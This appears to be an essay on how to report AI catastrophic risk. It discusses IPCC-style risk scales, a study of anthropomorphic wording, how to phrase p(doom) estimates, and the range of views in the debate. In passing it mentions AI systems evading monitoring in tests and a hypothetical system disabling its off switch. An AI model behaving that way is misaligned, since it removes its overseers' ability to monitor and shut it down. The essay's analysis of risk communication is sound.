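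Broad categories are also useful in risk registers. The British government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs beds and protective equipment in a pandemic whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI system released the virus, though the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent the release.

### The IPCC's reasons for concern

Since 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has sorted the dangers of global warming into five "reasons for concern". The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* lists them as harm to unique and threatened systems (such as coral reefs), extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and abrupt or irreversible changes (such as the collapse of an ice sheet).

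For each climate risk, experts judge how much warming would raise it from undetectable to moderate, then high, then very high. The Met Office gives the loss of the Amazon forest as an example. The experts put the three transitions at about 1, 2 and 3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range around each. They also state their confidence, which for abrupt changes as a whole was high for the first transition, medium for the second and low for the third, because projections of sea level are uncertain at higher temperatures.

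These are also judgements, though the experts can draw on a large scientific literature. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IPCC has gradually adopted a procedure in which experts first make individual assessments, then share and discuss them over several rounds. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the latest set.

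The IPCC's five reasons for concern cover kinds of damage that share one cause, warming, whereas the four AI threats have different causes. AI researchers could therefore borrow the IPCC's procedure but not its categories. They would also need to replace temperature, probably with a different scale for each threat. For bioweapon uplift, the scale could be how much better novices do at relevant tasks with AI than with the internet alone. For misaligned agents, it could be the length of task that a system can complete without supervision, combined with its success at evading monitoring in tests. For power concentration, it could be the share of military and official work that AI can do without human cooperation, and for authoritarian manipulation, the share of private communication that a government can analyse automatically. Experts would then judge where on each scale the risk becomes high.

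Safeguards would change the risk from each threat, just as flood defences change the harm from rising seas. The IPCC's simplified diagram of its five reasons for concern assumes little adaptation to climate change, but some of its other diagrams compare different levels of adaptation. An AI version could show each threat with weak and with strong safeguards.

Marbaix and colleagues also found problems that would be worse for AI. Between the fifth and sixth IPCC assessments, new evidence moved several of the transitions by roughly 1 °C, which is a large change when the Amazon goes from moderate to very high risk within 2 °C. The experts' reasons were sometimes hard to recover because nobody had collected them systematically. Evidence on AI is thinner and changes faster, so people assessing AI risks should record their reasons when they make each judgement. They would also have to publish more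 often than the IPCC, whose full assessments are years apart, or an AI system might pass a danger point before the next edition.

### "AI wants" and "AI will kill"

Many critics say human-like descriptions of AI mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributing human abilities or traits to AI systems changes people's opinions.

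Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered more questions. Four groups read neutral explanations, two about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube). For each technology, one version used human-like language and the other avoided it. For example, one text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, which left 815.

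To measure responsibility, the study described harms involving AI and asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by blame. For loss of control, participants rated several statements, including one that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems. The table shows six of the 13 outcomes. "No effect" means that the evidence favoured little or no effect, and "unclear" means that the evidence didn't show whether there was an effect.

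| Outcome | Human-like wording, both technologies | Human-like wording, language models only | Doomsday packet, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | No effect | Unclear | No effect |
| Responsibility of the developer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Responsibility of the AI system | No effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| Loss of human control | No effect | Unclear | Unclear |
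| Confidence in safety testing | No effect | No effect | Fell |
| View of AI's effect on society | No effect | No effect | More negative |

Human-like wording therefore made little immediate difference, but the articles' content could change people's minds. There was very strong evidence that the Doomsday packet worsened opinions of AI's effect on society. The fall in confidence in safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, and the calculation had no comparison group. Comparisons between the two wordings don't have this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

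People who read the Doomsday packet also seemed to use more human-like language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the figure they report is about as small as one they call weak elsewhere.

The results suggest that changing "AI wants" to "AI is trained to" would do little to calm or alarm readers straight away. They are weaker evidence about "AI will kill", because the two wordings appeared only in neutral explanations and the Doomsday packet had no version without human-like language. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of exposure. The result for language models alone was unclear on loss of control, the subject closest to extinction warnings.

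The phrase "AI will kill millions" names the wrong actor in an article about terrorists, who would do the killing with AI's help, but AI is the right subject in an article about misaligned agents. "AI wants to survive" is vague about what happened. If a system disabled its off switch in a test, a reporter can write exactly that, and readers can understand the danger without deciding whether a machine has desires.

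### Answering "What is your p(doom)?"

A researcher who hears this question should define the outcome, give a period and divide the probability by cause. An invented answer might be:

"I think there is about a 6 per cent chance that AI leads to the death of nearly everyone by 2040. About 4 points of that come from systems we can't control, 1.5 from engineered pandemics and half a point from wars that AI makes worse. Separately, I'd give 5 per cent to a permanent dictatorship that most people survive. These figures are judgements and assume no major new regulation."

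The answer counts each catastrophe only under its first cause, so the parts add up to the total. It gives the figure for dictatorship separately, so that listeners don't mistake it for a chance of death. If a programme allows only one sentence, the researcher could say, "I put the chance of nearly everyone dying by 2040 at about 6 per cent, and most of that risk comes from AI we can't control."

Axios observed in September that people inside an AI company may say "10 per cent" to mean that they are very uncertain about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would the chance of a plane crash. Anyone reporting such a number should therefore include what it is based on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard way to calculate a p(doom), and each estimate combines guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

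Dividing the probability also makes it more useful to other researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits it into four components for an economic model. The paper reports that there were no known expert estimates for any of them, so it uses rough guesses loosely linked to experts' public statements.

Some researchers, like Narayanan and Kapoor, reject such probability estimates altogether. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records a similar argument, that a valid probability requires past cases and a known mechanism. Someone who accepts this can still say which threat worries them most, what evidence would change their mind and which precaution they would take first. A forecaster can reply that people must make decisions about unprecedented events, and that a stated number is easier to criticise than a hidden one. The reply is stronger if the forecaster has said what the number covers.

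### More than two camps

People disagree about how soon AI will do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power, and how much control anyone has over the technology's direction. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Reporters often present disagreement about AI as a dispute between two groups, one worried about extinction and the other about present harms such as bias. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls this a caricature. The usual labels also describe these concerns poorly, since bias will remain a problem for the foreseeable future and a loss of control could cause serious harm within a decade.

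Even people who reject extinction warnings do so for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* sorts speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Four speakers argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out real concerns, two argued that nobody can validly assign doom a probability, and two argued that the danger is too distant to be urgent. Calling them all sceptics would obscure the fact that evidence of rapid AI progress would bear mainly on the argument about distance.

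The division into two camps has some basis. Bristow and colleagues themselves consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI a main source of disagreement, because it affects how people judge urgency, spending and regulation. Field also found two clusters of experts, though questions about coups and surveillance might have divided the same people differently.

Journalists can report this variety by naming the question two people disagree on, instead of introducing one as a "doomer" and the other as a sceptic. They can also report where the two agree. Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on a particular point, and tests of disputed claims, such as studies that opponents design together. They warn that if people sort themselves into two hostile groups, party politics may take over the debate and block the rules that both groups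 want.

### What precision costs

A precise message takes more words. The four rewritten headlines have 10 to 12 words each, compared with seven in the original, and each needs several more sentences to answer all the questions. Many readers will see only the headline, so it should name the actor, even if the probability comes later in the text.

Precise reporting may also attract less attention than "AI could wipe out humanity", which is frightening and easy to repeat. How much less is uncertain, since warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about existential risk in a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

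The harm that separate reporting could do to a coalition is clearer, since the 22-word statement of 2023 attracted many signatures partly by naming no cause. Opponents can also present disagreements about causes as proof that the experts don't know what they fear. But if views vary as much as Bristow and colleagues believe, the disagreement already exists, and a vague statement only postpones the argument until someone has to choose a policy.

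Campaigners can reduce these drawbacks by opening with a broad warning and then naming specific causes. A statement could begin, "AI could cause disasters that kill millions of people or end democratic government", and then give one sentence each to bioweapons, misaligned agents, seizures of power and state manipulation. Some people would still share only the opening, but reporters and legislators who wanted the details would have them in the signatories' own words.

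The organisers could also let each person sign the opening and mark which of the four threats they consider serious. They would keep most of the signatures, and readers could see how many signatories feared each threat. A threat with few marks could look unimportant, even if the people who marked it knew the most about it. Publishing each signatory's field next to their choices would help readers judge.
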